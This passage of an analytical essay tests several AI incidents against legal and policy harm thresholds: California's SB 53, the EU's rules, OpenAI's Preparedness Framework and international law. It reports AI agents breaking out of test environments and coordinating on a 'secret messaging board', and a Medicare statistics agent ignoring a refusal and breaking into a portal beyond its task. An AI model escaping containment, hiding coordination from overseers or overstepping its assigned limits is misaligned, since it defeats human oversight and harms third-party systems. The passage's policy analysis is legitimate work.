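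OpenAI would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

It is less clear whether the break-in was a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to California. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Deceiving the developer can count without an injury, and Fortune (2026) describes the agents as coordinating on a "secret messaging board". OpenAI could argue that breaking through a technical barrier does not deceive anyone. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably would not apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking.

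The damage fell far short of what OpenAI defines as severe harm, but the agents' hacking skill was much closer to the company's Critical level. Without human help, the agents exploited unknown flaws in the systems of at least two organisations, including OpenAI itself, though a Critical model could do this to many. OpenAI said the incident showed that its models' hacking abilities "do apply in real-world settings", and promised to review it under its Preparedness Framework.

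The break-in may also be evidence of a risk of transboundary harm, even though both companies are based in the United States. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a low probability of disastrous harm is enough. Another government could argue that agents capable of this break-in might shut down a foreign power grid, although it would still have to show that the harm came from the activity's "physical consequences".

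The pathogen case has the opposite result. Its 60 deaths exceed California's threshold, and SB 53 lists expert help with a biological weapon, so the risk the law describes has become actual harm. Sixty deaths are far too few to meet OpenAI's definition, but they would still be strong evidence that the model could contribute to severe harm, because the next pathogen might spread further.

Luck matters much more when a test counts harm. If ten of the victims had been out of town that day and nobody else had been seriously injured, the toll would have been 50, which is not "more than 50". The model would have given the same help, and using it again would be no less risky.

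### Why is the Medicare case so hard to place?

The Medicare agent was in one respect more worrying than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because it was only supposed to look up statistics, while OpenAI had told those agents to find ways to break into systems. It evaded control and broke into a computer system, which resembles the conduct on California's list. But breaking into an old statistics portal is little evidence that an agent could injure 50 people, and even less that it could kill thousands.

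Under the EU's Code, the outcome depends on what makes a cybersecurity breach "serious". Marles's description suggests that the damage was not serious, but the breach could still qualify because of the way the agent ignored a refusal. The classification matters because serious breaches must be reported within five days. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, 29 days later, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public. After tightening its monitoring, it told the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

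It is also uncertain whether anyone committed a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which appears to be a republished news story, claims that the agent broke no current law. But it also says police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court has tested the claim. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Cyprus Mail that governments should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones.

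The *Terms of Reference* that Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) published in September list reporting thresholds among the subjects of an urgent review. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review only asks officials to consider reporting requirements and does not create any. The duty to report is therefore less settled than Infobae suggests when it says companies will have to disclose at once if a model acts out of control. Infobae also reports that the government has not said what "out of control" means.

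### Why do the chatbot deaths meet only the EU's test?

The chatbot deaths are the only real case here in which anybody died, yet they clearly meet at most one of the five tests. The EU's test requires only one death, and it covers deaths that an AI system led to "directly or indirectly". A regulator would still need evidence that the conversations contributed to a death. OpenAI's knowledge of the risk could matter in a lawsuit, and Gizmodo notes that the company has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

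California's law requires a single incident, and these people died at different times and places. A court might treat one badly trained version of a chatbot as a single incident, but the chatbot would also have to have done something on the law's list. The closest item is conduct that would be murder if a human did it. That item fits poorly, because a person who encouraged a friend's delusions without intending anyone to die would not normally be guilty of murder.

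The other tests fit even less well. ENMOD's definition of "severe" includes significant harm to human life, but the negotiators were thinking of effects such as floods and earthquakes, not individual deaths. The harm in the Connecticut case did not cross a border. If a chatbot contributed to a death abroad, the victim's government would have to persuade a court that a conversation has "physical consequences".

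### Why do the outage and the frauds divide the tests?

California's law does not cover the outage, mainly because the agents stopped working rather than helping with a weapon, attacking anyone or evading control. That would still be true if the same update had stopped the agents in a country of 50 million and people had died at the same rate, causing 2,000 deaths. That toll might meet OpenAI's figure of thousands, but OpenAI's framework deals with what a model is capable of, not how reliable it is.

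The EU's test covers the outage because people died. If nobody had died, the disruption might not count as "irreversible", and the regulator would have to show serious harm to health or property. A threshold based on national output would not necessarily cover the outage. Even if the outage had stopped all production for ten days, the loss would be about 2.7% of the year's output, below the 5% used in the earlier example.

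Whether the outage is transboundary harm depends on what counts as the activity. The small state would say the activity was developing and updating the agents, which happened in the United States. The American government could reply that the activity was running a water system, which happened entirely within the small state. The small state has a reasonable case over the water outage, because dry taps and illness are physical effects. Its losses from the banking failure would probably be excluded as economic harm.

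Together, the frauds cause three times the $1 billion in financial damage that California requires, and theft by unsupervised agents is on the state's list. They still don't meet its definition because each fraud is a separate incident, like the thefts from 60 banks in the earlier example. A prosecutor would have to link 33,334 average frauds to pass $1 billion. The AI Act sets no minimum for serious harm to property, so a European regulator could consider the whole loss, or decide that losing $30,000 is serious for an ordinary household.

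ENMOD's wording gives the strangest result. The frauds are severe because they harm economic resources, long-lasting because they continue for a year, and widespread if one counts the whole area where the victims live. They would qualify even if the treaty required all three conditions, whereas the pathogen and the outage would fail that stricter test because both end too soon. Few people would consider a year of fraud worse than 60 deaths. Area and duration are reasonable measures of damage to a landscape, but much weaker measures of the gravity of a crime committed over the internet.

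### Which of these cases do the UN warnings seem to mean?

The pathogen and the outage come closest to what the UN warnings describe. Bengio spoke of catastrophic harm "due to malicious users", which fits the pathogen, though 60 deaths are far fewer than a pandemic would cause. Türk warned that failing agents could leave whole populations without water and financial services, which nearly describes the outage. The damage in neither case counts as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, and California's definition covers only the pathogen. The EU's test covers both, but it would also cover a single death.

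The Hugging Face break-in fits the other half of Bengio's sentence, about AI causing harm "on its own", but only as a warning sign. It also fits Türk's description of an AI that is "too powerful" because it escapes its testing environment. The Medicare agent is harder to classify because OpenAI had sent it onto the internet and the barrier it broke belonged to someone else.

The UN texts include the other two cases but do not clearly call them catastrophic. The Panel mentioned fraud soon after warning of "catastrophic outcomes", but as something AI could make easier for novices. It did not give an amount of money. It described the kind of harm behind the chatbot deaths as "serious".
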